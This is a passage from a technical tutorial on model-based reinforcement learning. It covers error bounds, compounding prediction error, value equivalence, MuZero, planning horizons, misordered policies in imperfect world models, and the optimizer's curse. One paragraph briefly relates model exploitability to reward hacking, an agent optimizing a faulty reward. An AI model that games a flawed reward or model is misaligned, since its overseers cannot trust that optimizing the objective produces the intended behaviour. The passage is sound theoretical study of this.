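Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches this bound, so lowering it requires further assumptions. Suppose the courier has a contract that pays 1 a day and never ends, but the courier's model predicts a 1% chance each day that it ends for good. At γ = 0.99 the contract is worth 100 in the environment and 50.3 in the model, so the error is 49.7, which equals the bound. A discount of 0.99 acts like a 1% chance at every step that all rewards stop. The model's mistake nearly doubles that chance and so roughly halves the effective horizon. At γ = 0.9 the chance of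 stopping is already 10%, and another percentage point makes little difference.

An agent that picks the best policy in its model can lose up to twice the bound, since it may undervalue the policy that is truly best and overvalue the one it picks. This loss can reach 1.65 out of 10 at γ = 0.9 and 99.5 out of 100 at γ = 0.99. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) uses the tight bound to derive a safe horizon for ranking policies. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that, since no better analysis of the gap is available, any improvement has to come from training models for a different objective. The bound is a worst case, and in most environments the same prediction errors reduce value less than they do when the loss of a contract is permanent.

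### When predicted states drift

Total variation distance is the same whether a prediction misses by a metre or a kilometre, but people who build robots usually care about the size of the miss. A model that predicts one step at a time uses each prediction as the input to the next, so an error in a predicted state carries over, and the dynamics can enlarge or shrink it. Researchers call the growth of these errors *compounding error*.

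Suppose the courier has a round of twenty stops and predicts, stop by stop, how many minutes late the round is running. Each prediction adds a new error of at most one minute. If the error so far is e, then the error after the next stop is at most

L × e + 1

L is the *Lipschitz constant* of the dynamics, the largest factor by which one step can multiply the distance between two starting points. After k stops, the error is at most 1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹ minutes.

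On a relaxed schedule, the slack between stops absorbs a fifth of any lateness, so L is 0.8 and the error stays below 5 minutes however long the round is. In the evening rush, the courier's one-step predictions are just as good, but each minute of lateness leads to heavier traffic, which adds another 12 seconds. L is then 1.2, and the error can reach 187 minutes after twenty stops.

Asadi, Misra and Littman proved a similar result for random dynamics in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018). As *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains, they measure error with the *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average distance one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other. The growth factor in their bound is the smaller of the model's and the environment's Lipschitz constants.

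How much a drifting state changes value depends on how sharply value varies with the state. Suppose that shifting the state by one unit never changes a policy's value by more than C. A one-step error of ε then produces a value error of at most γCε/(1−γ). This bound has one explicit factor of the horizon, 1/(1−γ). *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Ramadge, 2020) points out that C can also grow with the horizon, because value adds up all the later rewards. There may also be no usable C. For example, a nudge to the leg of a robot that is barely keeping its balance may make it fall and lose reward for a long time.

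Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, measured this drift in neural networks that predict one step at a time. Their main test used a simulated linear system with three state variables and adjustable *poles*. These numbers determine whether a disturbance dies out (below 1 in size) or grows (above 1). When the poles were well below 1, the prediction error soon levelled off. It got much worse as the poles approached 1, and above 1 it grew too fast to plot. Random noise made predictions less accurate overall but didn't make them diverge faster. Increasing the number of state variables from 3 to as many as 81 also had little effect on the growth, as long as the variables' combined influence on one another stayed limited.

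Lambert and colleagues report that by the time the error levelled off, the predictions were usually useless for control. On the linear system, a model that always predicts zero, which cannot be used for control, had about the same error as the neural network. The ranking of model types also changed from task to task. These measurements are out of date as a guide to how accurate learned models are, but the Lipschitz argument predicts the same dependence on the dynamics for any one-step model.

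### Errors that spread through a network

In many environments, the growth factor also depends on how the parts are connected. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026) studies models of networks, such as software tools that call one another. For a network with fixed connections, the paper's growth factor is the network's *spectral radius* multiplied by a number that depends on the learned model. The spectral radius measures how strongly the connections can amplify a signal that repeatedly passes along them. For 50 parts, the spectral radius is about 2 if they form a chain and 49 if every part connects to every other.

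If the connections change, the model has to predict them too, and each kind of error can increase the other. For instance, a wrong traffic forecast may lead the courier to predict the wrong road closures, which then make the next traffic forecast worse. Suppose each kind of error would shrink to 0.9 of its size per step on its own, but also adds 0.2 of its size to the other kind. Song and Cai's formula then gives a joint growth factor of 1.1, so the errors grow instead of fading.

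Song and Cai's experiments only partly support the theory. They report that error tended to grow faster in runs with a higher estimated growth factor. But the average factors for the different kinds of network ranged from about 9 to 225. Errors growing at those rates would quickly become enormous, yet the typical error hardly changed between 4 and 32 steps. The fully connected network had the highest factor but the lowest error after 32 steps, and none of its three runs diverged. All three runs diverged on a network in which a few hubs have most of the connections, although its factor was only 24. For now, the theory explains how errors can spread but doesn't reliably predict on which networks they will grow.

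The evidence about training is clearer. Song and Cai tested models on networks with changing connections. After 32 steps, models trained on such networks had about one eleventh the error of models trained on fixed networks.

### Is compounding error the fault of planning with a model?

Jiang (2024) argues in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that theory doesn't support ranking model-free methods above model-based ones because of compounding error, as many practitioners do. The error in the simulation lemma grows in proportion to the horizon when measured as a share of the largest possible value. Almost all methods that learn from single steps, including many model-free ones, accumulate error at least that fast. The error of popular model-free methods often grows with the square of the horizon when the task is to find a good policy.

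Jiang suggests that the bad reputation comes partly from how people train models. The lemma requires a small total variation distance. *Maximum likelihood* training, which picks the model that gives the observed data the highest probability, can achieve this if there is enough data with good coverage and the true environment is among the candidates. But researchers often train the model to predict a single next state by minimizing the squared distance to the actual one. If the bridge is open on 65% of days and the model represents "open" as 1 and "closed" as 0, the prediction with the lowest average squared error is 0.65, or a bridge about two thirds open. The bridge is never in that state, so the model has no data for predicting what comes next. One remedy is to train the model on its own predictions. Jiang cites a 2017 paper by Erik Talvitie in which models trained on raw images generated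 configurations that the real system could never produce.

A model with small squared error may not meet the lemma's condition, even when nothing is random. If the model predicts one exact state and the environment moves to another a millimetre away, the total variation distance is 1, its maximum. The model can still be good enough if nearby states have similar values. Jiang's example is a standard control engineering problem with linear dynamics and known Gaussian noise, where minimizing squared error is also equivalent to maximizing likelihood.

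Another method is to train the model only to predict rewards over several steps, as the game-playing program MuZero does. Jiang shows that in a random environment this can favour a false model over the true one. In an example adapted from his, exactly one of two tunnels is open each morning, with equal probability, and a courier who checks first can always take the open one. The open tunnel gives a reward of 1 and the closed one 0. The data come from a courier who chose at random. Training scores a model by replaying that courier's choices in it and comparing the resulting rewards with the actual ones. The true model draws the open tunnel at random, independently of which one was actually open. The two match only half the time, so the model's average squared error is 1/2. A false model in which both tunnels always give a reward of 1/2 has an error of only 1/4. Training therefore selects the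 false model, which predicts an expected reward of 1/2 for checking first when the true value is 1.

Jiang offers the training loss as one possible explanation and supports it with constructed examples, not experiments. The favourable theory also assumes realizability, meaning that the model class contains the true dynamics. If it doesn't, the total variation distance may stay large no matter how much data the agent collects.

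### How far ahead to plan with a poor model

An agent that can't improve its model can still choose how far ahead to plan. A shorter planning horizon gives errors less time to accumulate but ignores later rewards. In 2015, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues showed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that when an agent has estimated its model from data, planning with a shorter horizon can produce a better policy than planning with the true horizon.

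Suppose a courier must choose between two kinds of contract. One pays 0.6 a day and the other 0.5, and each has a 1% chance per day of ending for good. The courier doesn't know these chances and estimates them from records of 400 days of each kind. By luck, the better-paid contracts ended six times and the others twice, so the estimates are 1.5% and 0.5% per day. Planning with the true discount of 0.99, the courier values the better-paid contract at 24.1 and the other at 33.4, and chooses the other. Their true values are 30.2 and 25.1, so the courier loses about 5 in expected value. With a shorter horizon, set by a discount of 0.9, the courier would value them at 5.3 and 4.8 and choose correctly. But a shorter horizon isn't always safer. If the estimates had been right, it would have led the courier to choose the better-paid contract and lose 9.3 in expected value.

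*Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the two parts of the bound that Jiang and colleagues proved on this loss. The first is the loss from planning with a lower discount factor than the true one, which disappears as the planning discount approaches the true one. The second comes from errors in the model. It shrinks as the agent gets more samples of each transition, and grows with the planning horizon and with the number of policies that could be optimal under some set of transition probabilities. If the agent cares only about the immediate reward, which it knows, errors in the transitions don't affect its choice. As the horizon grows, more policies could be optimal, and a chance error is more likely to make a bad one look best.

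The best horizon therefore depends on how accurate the model is. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting* reports that intermediate discounts work best and that the best discount rises as the model becomes more accurate. *POMRL* (2022) found the same pattern in small experiments with 5 to 50 samples per task.

The effect of planning with a lower discount also depends on the environment. *On shallow planning under partial observability* (2024) builds on the fact that above a certain discount, the optimal policy stops changing. An agent that plans with any discount above that level loses no value by being shortsighted, even if the discount is lower than the true one. For the courier's single trips across the river, that level is zero.

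A model may be reliable in some states and poor in others, so *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) sets the horizon for each state according to the accumulated model error around it. The agent can also start many short rollouts from states it has actually visited. Fan and Ramadge prove a bound on this method's value error. The bound increases with rollout length, which favours short rollouts.

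Many planners also carry out only the first action of each plan, then observe the real result and plan again. *HaM-World* (2026) points out that such planners never need accurate predictions twenty steps ahead. It estimates that they use predictions about 3 to 12 steps ahead, and planning further did not consistently help in its tests.

*Certified World Models* (2026) tried to calculate the right planning depth in advance. It certifies the number of steps over which a model's predictions stay within a chosen tolerance, and compares this with the depth that earns the most reward. On Acrobot, a simulated two-link arm that has to swing itself upright, the best depth was half the certified horizon for both versions of the model (41 of 82 steps for one, 78 of 156 for the other). Planning to the full certified horizon did no better than a depth found by trial and error, and the paper calls the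 result inconclusive. Two models on one task are also too few to show that halving the certified horizon would work elsewhere.

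## Which prediction errors change the choice

The simulation lemma limits how wrong an agent can be about the value of each policy, but the agent chooses by comparing values. The *margin* is the true difference in value between two options. Model errors change the choice between them only if they shift the estimated difference towards the worse option by more than the margin.

When the true chance of an open bridge is 0.65, crossing is worth 6.5 and the ring road 7, so the ring road is better by 0.5. Each extra 0.01 in the courier's estimate adds 0.1 to the predicted value of crossing, so the courier can overestimate the chance by up to 0.05 and still take the ring road. Underestimates don't change the choice. When the true chance is 0.90, crossing is better by 2. The courier can then underestimate the chance by up to 0.20 and still cross, and overestimates don't change the choice.

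Errors that affect both options equally cancel out. Suppose the courier forgets about roadworks near the depot that lower the reward of both routes by 3. Both predictions are 3 too high, but the difference between them is still right. Errors in opposite directions add up. If the courier overrates the bridge by 0.3 and underrates the ring road by 0.3, neither mistake alone would change the choice, but together they change it because their total of 0.6 exceeds the margin of 0.5.

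When two options are nearly tied, a tiny error can change the choice. If the true chance is 0.699, an estimate of 0.701 sends the courier the wrong way, though the loss is only 0.01 per trip. A wrong choice loses the true difference in value between the options. Because an error must be larger than that difference to reverse the choice, the loss is always smaller than the error in the predicted difference. A small error in a probability can still cause a large loss when the stakes are high, such as when the bridge might collapse.

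The same reasoning applies to whole policies. If the model's error in value is at most D for every policy, a margin above 2D between two policies guarantees that the agent chooses the better one. For prediction errors of 0.01 and a discount of 0.9, 2D is 1.65 out of 10, the same figure as the tight bound gave. Many pairs of similar policies differ by less than that, so whether the agent chooses correctly between them depends on which errors the model makes.

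Some errors don't affect the difference. Suppose the courier's model also predicts how many boats will pass under the bridge, and is badly wrong about them. Neither route's reward depends on the boats, so the courier chooses as well as before. A measure that adds up all prediction errors could still rate this model below one that predicts the boats perfectly but puts the chance of an open bridge at 0.75 instead of 0.65.

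### Models that only need to get values right

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn this idea into a definition. Take a set of policies and a set of functions v, each of which assigns a number to every state, such as an estimate of what the state is worth. Two models are *value equivalent* for these sets if, for every policy and function in them and from every state, both models give the same result for

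E[ r + γv(s′) ]

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and the average is over the policy's actions and the model's predictions. Many planners repeat this calculation, called the *Bellman update*, until they arrive at a policy's value. A planner that uses only these policies and functions gets the same answers from both models.

For example, suppose the bridge is open with probability 0.65, closed by wind with probability 0.30 and closed for repairs with probability 0.05. The courier's model swaps the last two probabilities, giving 0.05 for wind and 0.30 for repairs. The total variation distance is 0.25, but the model's estimate of the value of crossing is still correct at 6.5, because a closed bridge gives a reward of 0 whatever the cause.

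Now suppose a ferry starts running beside the bridge during repairs, except in high wind, and arriving by ferry gives a reward of 5. Heading for the bridge is now worth 6.5 + 0.05 × 5 = 6.75, which is less than the ring road's 7. The model's estimate is 6.5 + 0.30 × 5 = 8, so the courier heads for the bridge and loses 0.25 per trip because of an error that was harmless before the ferry existed.

Adding a policy or function to the sets can only rule models out. Grimm and colleagues prove that if the sets contain all policies and all functions, only a perfect model remains. They also calculate how quickly the set of equivalent models shrinks. In an environment with 20 states, 5 actions and known rewards, one policy per action is enough to cover every policy. With ten independent functions, the set of equivalent models can still have up to 1,000 dimensions, but with twenty it contains only the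 true transition probabilities.

This freedom is useful to an agent whose model is too small to represent everything. Maximum likelihood training may miss a value-equivalent model that the agent could represent, because it fits the model to everything there is to predict. Grimm and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on small navigation and control tasks. They trained models of restricted size on data collected with random actions, planned with each model and tested the resulting policies in the environment. Training for value equivalence generally led to better policies, and the advantage was largest for the most restricted models.

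*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this approach as a form of misspecification suited to the task, since the model still gives correct values even where it predicts observations wrongly. But someone has to choose the policies and functions before knowing which ones the planner needs. Grimm and colleagues suggest using functions the agent can represent, although this doesn't protect an agent whose rewards later change, as the courier's rewards did when the ferry started.

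### What MuZero's model learns

MuZero is the best-known program that trains its model in this way. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, planned with the true rules of the game. MuZero learns its own model and still reached superhuman strength in Go, chess and shogi. It turns what it observes into an internal list of numbers, predicts how those numbers change with each action, and searches a tree of possible action sequences. In training it imagines K steps ahead along a sequence of actions that it really took. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021) gives the quantity it minimizes as

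Σ (policy error + value error + reward error)

with the sum running over steps 0 to K. The target for the reward is the reward MuZero actually received. The value target combines several later rewards with the search's own estimate of what follows, and the policy target is how often the search tried each action. Nothing in the sum compares a predicted state with a real one.

A variant of the principle explains why this can work. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) analyses MuZero's training using a condition under which the model must give the right value for every policy in a set, but need not match every single update. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) reports that a simplified version of MuZero's loss is an upper bound on the model's error by this standard, so reducing the loss also limits the error.

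He et al. trained 30 MuZero agents on each of two simple control tasks and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, all without randomness, the setting for which MuZero was designed. They then compared the rewards that the learned models predicted for various policies with the true rewards. The models were generally not accurate enough to evaluate policies, and they were less accurate for policies that differed more from those that had collected the training data. This limits planning, because a planner can improve on its current behaviour only by evaluating different behaviour.

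MuZero nevertheless played much better with search than without it throughout training. Jinke He and colleagues point to the *policy prior*, MuZero's learned guess about which actions are good, which steers the search towards familiar actions, where the model is more accurate. MuZero's estimate of how good each position is may also account for part of the gain. The researchers speculate that the model mainly helps MuZero represent values and policies well, and does less to help it discover new policies.

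### Equal total error, unequal plans

Most people still judge world models by overall prediction error, assuming that lower error gives better control. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as current practice and disputes the assumption. *Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) tested the assumption by holding total error fixed and moving it from one part of the state to another.

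The environment is an 8 × 8 grid, divided by a wall with one door. The agent has to pick up a key, open the door and reach a goal within 60 steps. Twelve numbers describe the state. Six matter to the task: the positions of the agent and the key, whether the agent carries the key, and whether the door is open. The other six describe distractions, such as a coloured light and objects that move at random. The agent plans up to four steps ahead, takes the first action of the best plan and then plans again from the real state.

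Wang and colleagues built 48 models by adding noise to the true dynamics, with separate noise levels for the relevant and irrelevant numbers. They also trained seven more models, which were neural networks. They measured total error as the average squared error over all twelve numbers and ten predicted steps. Their alternative measure, *decision-relevant prediction error*, counts only the six relevant numbers.

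Two of the noisy models had nearly the same total error, 0.151 and 0.152. One had all its added noise on irrelevant numbers and reached the goal in 97% of episodes, as often as a model with perfect dynamics. The other had most of its harmful noise on relevant numbers and reached the goal in only 37%. Over all 55 models, the rank correlation with success was −0.25 for total error and −0.84 for decision-relevant error, where −1 would mean that lower error always goes with higher success.

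The experiment arguably partly assumes its result, because the planner reads only the six relevant numbers, so errors in the others cannot affect it. Wang and colleagues accept that decisions depend on decision-relevant information by definition, and present the size of the effect as their finding. Raising the noise in the irrelevant numbers increased total error by a factor of up to about 90 without changing the success rate. The results for noise in the relevant numbers suggest something like a decision margin. The planner rounds positions to the nearest cell, and noise of 0.10 cells per step did no measurable harm, but noise of 0.20 reduced success to 85% and noise of 0.30 reduced it to 46%.

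Wang and colleagues also changed the task while keeping the world the same. In the new task, the coloured light shows which of two cells is the goal, and the other cell is a hazard that ends the episode. One model had noise on the light and a total error of 0.310. Another had the same amount of noise on a different distraction and a total error of 0.333. Both had succeeded 97% of the time in the original task. In the new one, the first model dropped to 82% despite its lower total error, while the second stayed at 97%. Wang and colleagues call this a reversal of the models' ranking, although the two were tied on the first task. The result does show that whether a model's errors are harmless depends on the task it is used for.

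The learned models were harder to judge, as these examples show.

| Model | Total error | Decision-relevant error | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on irrelevant numbers | 0.151 | 0.000 | 97% |
| Noise mostly on relevant numbers | 0.152 | 0.234 | 37% |
| Learned, all numbers weighted equally | 0.145 | 0.076 | 75% |
| Learned, extra weight on key and door events | 0.128 | 0.043 | 79% |
| Learned, relevant numbers only | 0.102 | 0.011 | 4% |
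| Learned, less data | 0.355 | 0.383 | 70% |

The learned model with the lowest decision-relevant error almost always failed. It had been trained only on the relevant numbers, and its imagined states drifted away from anything in its training data. Among the seven learned models, both error measures had a correlation of +0.43 with success, so if anything, larger errors went with better results. Seven models are too few to conclude much, but these results don't support using decision-relevant error to rank models trained in practice. The strong correlations come from the 48 models whose errors Wang and colleagues designed.

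Average error can also hide failures on rare events. Another network learned from 12,000 random moves, which seldom included picking up the key. When the agent did pick it up, the model predicted 0.19 for the "carrying" number instead of 1. The planner treats the door as passable only if this number reaches 0.5, so every imagined route to the goal ended at the wall and the agent never succeeded. Yet the model's average error on the carrying number was 0.070, slightly lower than a competent model's 0.080, because pickups were rare in the data. Giving such events more weight in training may help, but the improvement from 75% to 79% in the table is within measurement uncertainty.

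To measure decision-relevant error, a designer must first know which numbers are relevant. A simple list of them worked as well as exact weights, but the list has to leave out irrelevant numbers. When Wang and colleagues wrongly included the coloured light, the correlation among the 48 designed models weakened from −0.98 to −0.45. They also tried to estimate relevance from data. They learned a model, used it to compute values and checked which numbers changed those values. This method put about 40% of the weight on irrelevant numbers, and the measure predicted success no better than total error did. An agent that doesn't yet know how to do a task well may also not know which errors matter in it.

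### When the scoring of plans hides a usable model

A planner can choose badly even with good predictions if it scores them badly. This is a particular risk with *latent world models*. Instead of predicting images, these models predict changes in a learned representation, which is a list of numbers that a network computes from an image. When the goal is a picture, the planner often prefers the plan whose predicted final representation is closest to the picture's. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a model can predict the near future accurately even if its representation is poorly suited to planning.

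*Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* (Vesessook and Yang, ICML 2026) studies a planner that optimizes a plan of many steps but carries out only the first few before planning again. If the planner scores each plan by the predicted state at the end, it uses a state that the agent never reaches under that plan. Scoring the predicted state at the point where the agent will stop and replan fixed performance on two standard tasks, and adding up costs along the way helped on most of a broader set. A tester who saw only the original results on these tasks might have blamed the model for the poor performance.

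Better timing was not enough on a deceptive navigation task. The best planner that scored each plan by a single distance or value succeeded 26.5% of the time, while a planner that chose intermediate waypoints and used a separate controller to reach them succeeded 78.8% to 92.7% of the time. Vesessook and Yang also report that a method that looked up the nearest recorded example remained strongly competitive, so the higher figures don't by themselves show how much the learned model contributed.

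A planner can also have a good success rate even when its scores rank action sequences badly. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, carried out the action sequences considered by the planners of two published latent models and compared the planners' rankings with the actual outcomes. In a maze task with a small search, one model's planner had at least one successful sequence among its final candidates in 130 of 144 episodes, but the sequence it scored highest succeeded in only 81.

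With the much larger search that the model's developers had used, the top-scored sequence succeeded 76% of the time, and a sequence picked at random from the final candidates succeeded 77% of the time. The scores had helped steer the search towards good candidates, but using them to choose among the final candidates did not improve the success rate. The agent still succeeded in 91% of episodes when it could replan, because it kept correcting its course from new observations.

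Zhang and Li also separated errors in prediction from errors in scoring. They rescored each final candidate using the real image at the end of the sequence instead of the predicted representation. On a scale where 0 means always picking the best candidate and 1 means picking at random, the planner's shortfall in the maze dropped from 0.61 to 0.06, so most of it came from prediction errors. On a task of pushing a block into place, the shortfall dropped only from 0.58 to 0.53. Perfect predictions would hardly have improved the choice there, because the distance between representations was a poor guide to success.

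### Why nearly every imperfect model misorders some policies

An agent might hope for a model that is wrong about values but always right about which of two policies is better. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that such models are rare exceptions. It calls a model and an environment *exploitable* if there are two policies π and π′ such that

V_M(π) > V_M(π′) and V_M̂(π′) > V_M̂(π)

This definition is *ordinal* because it depends only on the order of the values, not their size. It is also weaker than the usual meaning of model exploitation because it doesn't require an optimizer to find or prefer the misordered policy.

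The courier can illustrate the theorem on days when the weather is visible. Let c be the probability that the courier crosses on a calm day and w the probability of crossing on a windy one. The bridge is open on 90% of calm days and 30% of windy days, and three quarters of days are calm. Crossing gains 2 over the ring road on a calm day and loses 4 on a windy one, so the value of a policy is

7 + 1.5c − w

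Suppose the courier's model puts the chance of an open bridge on calm days at 0.88 instead of 0.90. A policy's value in the model is then 7 + 1.35c − w, where c and w are the fractions of calm and windy days on which the courier crosses. Never crossing is worth 7 in both the model and the environment. Crossing on half of calm days and 70% of windy days is worth 7.05 in the environment but only 6.975 in the model, so the model wrongly ranks it below never crossing.

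The general proof uses the *gradient*, the direction in which a small change of policy raises the value fastest. Here the gradients are (1.5, −1) in the environment and (1.35, −1) in the model. When two gradients point in different directions, some small change of policy raises one value and lowers the other. Making that change and its opposite from the same starting policy gives two policies that the model puts in the wrong order. The model orders all policies correctly only if its gradient always points in the same direction as the environment's. For example, a model with chances of 0.88 on calm days and 0.34 on windy ones gives the value 7 + 1.35c − 0.9w. Its chances are wrong for both kinds of day, but it keeps the ratio of 1.5 to 1, so it orders every policy correctly.

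In longer tasks, the value is a ratio of two polynomials in the policy's action probabilities rather than a simple sum. Because it has this form, if its gradients under the model and in the environment point the same way throughout even a small region of policies, they do so everywhere. The paper shows that in that case the model and the environment must rank all policies in the same order.

The theorem applies to environments with finitely many states and at least two actions, where every state is reachable and the model uses the correct rewards. The set of policies must include a region in which the agent can vary each action probability slightly and independently. Neither the model nor the environment may give every policy the same value, and the two must not order the policies identically. Under these conditions, the model always misorders at least one pair of policies. Without the weather,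 the courier's policy is a single number, the probability of crossing. A model that puts the bridge at 0.75 then orders every pair of policies correctly if the true value is 0.90, and incorrectly if it is 0.65.

Finite lists of policies are different. The courier has only four policies that don't randomize, and the model with 0.88 on calm days ranks all four correctly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* leaves open when a model's ordering of such a list can differ from the environment's without reversing any pair of policies.

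The result extends earlier work on *reward hacking*, where an agent optimizes a faulty reward function instead of a faulty model. In 2022, Joar Skalse and colleagues proved that, under similar conditions, two reward functions that order policies differently must rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Their proof relied on value being linear in the rewards. Value isn't linear in the transition probabilities, so the new theorem needed a different proof, which covers both faulty rewards and faulty models.

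### How far ahead the ranking is safe

Small reversals may not matter, so the paper also defines a tolerance ε. It calls a model ε-exploitable if, for some pair of policies, the environment prefers one by more than ε and the model prefers the other by more than ε. If the model's error in value is at most B for every policy, the two preferences together can add up to at most 2B. Both can exceed ε only if B does too. Setting Lobel and Parr's tight bound on B equal to ε and solving for the effective horizon gives the *safe horizon*

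H = ½ [ 1 + ε + √( (1−ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ]

where rewards lie between 0 and 1, and δ is the largest total variation distance between the model's and the environment's transition probabilities. At any effective horizon up to H, the model isn't ε-exploitable.

For δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the square root is √400 = 20, so H = ½(2 + 20) = 11. A model that misplaces at most 1% of the probability at each step can therefore safely support an effective horizon of 11, or a discount of about 0.91, if the designer tolerates reversals of up to 1 when the largest possible value is 11. For an effective horizon of 100 with the same tolerance, δ would have to be about 0.0001. A simpler rule, √(ε/δ), gives 10 in the first case. It always underestimates the safe horizon by at least (1+ε)/2, so the gap widens as the tolerance grows.

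No formula based on δ alone can do better. Suppose one action always keeps a paying contract going, the other carries a 1% risk per day of ending it permanently, and the model swaps the two actions' effects. At an effective horizon of 11, always taking the safe action is worth 11 and always taking the risky one is worth 10. The model swaps these values, so the safe action is better by exactly 1 in reality and worse by exactly 1 in the model. Both differences are larger at any longer horizon.

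Typical reversals can be much smaller than the bound. In one of the paper's three-state examples, with a discount of 0.9, δ is 0.81 and the bound is 8.79, but the largest reversal is 0.66. In another, δ is 0.64 and the largest reversal is 4.35, so the model with the smaller prediction error misorders policies by much more.

The tolerance also doesn't limit how much the agent can lose. If the worse policy scores only slightly higher in the model, the pair doesn't count as ε-exploitable, however much better the other policy performs in the environment. The bound on B limits the loss only to 2ε, which is 2 in the example with an effective horizon of 11.

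### Does an optimizer find the reversed pairs?

A misordered pair doesn't necessarily lead an optimizer to choose a bad policy. The courier's model with the value 0.88 misorders some pairs, but the best policy in that model is still to cross on every calm day and never on a windy one. That is also the best policy in the environment, where it is worth 8.5, so the model's error doesn't change what the courier does.

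The theorem also holds when only policies within any fixed distance of the best value are considered, so reversals aren't limited to policies that no sensible optimizer would consider, as those in the example may be. For instance, taking the ring road on 1% of calm days lowers the true value to 8.485, while crossing on 1.4% of windy days lowers it to 8.486. The courier's model ranks these two policies the wrong way round, but their true values differ by only 0.001. The theorem guarantees reversals among good policies, but it doesn't guarantee that any of them is large enough to matter. According to the paper, small, rare reversals are unlikely to raise real safety concerns.

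The optimizer's choice depends on how the model's errors are distributed over the policies it compares. To cause a wrong choice, the model has to overrate some policy enough to rank it above the best one, and a wide search is more likely to find such a policy than a narrow one. MuZero's search partly avoids these policies by staying close to familiar actions. Zhang and Li's planners could recover from a poor choice by replanning after a few steps, but replanning can't help an agent whose first mistake is irreversible, such as crossing a bridge that collapses.

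## Why the option that looks best tends to be overestimated

When an agent compares many options and picks the one with the highest estimated value, that estimate tends to be too high, even if the model's estimates for each option are right on average. This is because the agent is more likely to choose an option if the model overestimates its value than if the model underestimates it.

Suppose the true chance that the bridge is open is 0.65, so crossing is worth 6.5, and the courier estimates the chance from twenty trips. The courier crosses only if the estimate is above 0.70, which requires the bridge to have been open on at least fifteen of those trips. That happens about 25% of the time, and in those cases the courier values crossing at 7.86 on average, which is 1.36 too high. When the estimate is too low, the courier takes the ring road and never relies on that estimate for a crossing.

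Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the *optimizer's curse*. It is closely related to the *winner's curse* in auctions, where the builder who wins a contract with the lowest bid has probably underestimated the cost.

### The proof

Let the options have true values v₁, …, vₙ and estimates v̂₁, …, v̂ₙ. The estimates are *unbiased*, meaning that each one equals the true value on average over its possible errors. Call the option with the highest estimate c, for chosen, and the option with the highest true value b, for best. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof:

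v̂_c − v_c ≥ v̂_c − v_b ≥ v̂_b − v_b

The left inequality holds because v_b is at least v_c, and the right one because v̂_c is at least v̂_b. Which option is truly best doesn't depend on the errors, so v̂_b − v_b is zero on average. Therefore

E[v̂_c] ≥ E[v_c]

The difference between the two sides is the *expected disappointment*. The proof requires unbiased estimates, but their errors don't have to be independent or follow any particular distribution. A world model can give biased value estimates even when its transition probabilities are unbiased, because value over many steps isn't linear in those probabilities. A bias that all the estimates share adds to the effect of selection.

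*Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) relates the optimizer's curse to overfitting in machine learning, where the model that fits the training data best often does worse on new data.

In Smith and Winkler's simplest case, three options all have a true value of 0, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates overestimates the true value by 0.85 on average. The average overestimate is 0.56 with two options and 1.54 with ten. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a figure of about 2 for thirty options from a textbook by Russell and Norvig. The overestimate grows more and more slowly as options are added, reaching about 3.2 for a thousand options and 4.9 for a million.

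The overestimate is smaller when the options share errors. Suppose two options are equally good, each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low, and the agent picks the option with the higher estimate. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high three-quarters of the time, so the chosen option's estimate is 0.5 too high on average. That average falls to 0 if the errors always have the same sign and rises to 1 if they always have opposite signs.

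### Disappointment without a worse choice

When all the options are equally good, the agent is disappointed but loses nothing, because no other choice would have been better. In the table, three options have true values separated by equal gaps, and the errors are the same as before. The figures for disappointment and the chance of a correct choice come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, because a simulation error had made the original disappointment figures too small. The last column, calculated from the same assumptions, gives the average difference in true value between the best option and the chosen one.

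| Gap between true values | Expected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best | Loss from choosing wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 50% | 0.27 |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 66% | 0.33 |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 92% | 0.16 |
| 3.0 | 0.07 | 98% | 0.05 |

Disappointment falls steadily as the gap widens, but the loss rises and then falls. The loss is greatest when the gap is a little smaller than the typical error, because mistakes are then fairly common and each one loses a fair amount of value.

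The statistician Andrew Gelman, in a 2026 blog post also called *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the curse is an over-optimistic forecast rather than a bad decision. *Valuing Winners* (2026), on randomized experiments, adds that someone who only wants to pick the best treatment may do well with uncorrected estimates. The size of the estimate still matters to anyone who uses it to set a budget or to decide whether the best option is worth its cost.

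### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat an estimate as evidence about the true value, and to combine it with a prior by Bayes' rule. Suppose the prior for an option's true value is a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation τ, and the estimate x has a normal error with standard deviation σ. The corrected value is then

m + k(x − m), where k = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

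Statisticians call this *shrinkage*, because it pulls the estimate towards the prior mean. The noisier the estimate, the smaller k is and the stronger the pull.

If all the options have the same prior and equally noisy estimates, k is the same for all of them, so their ranking doesn't change. The agent makes the same choice as before but expects less from it.

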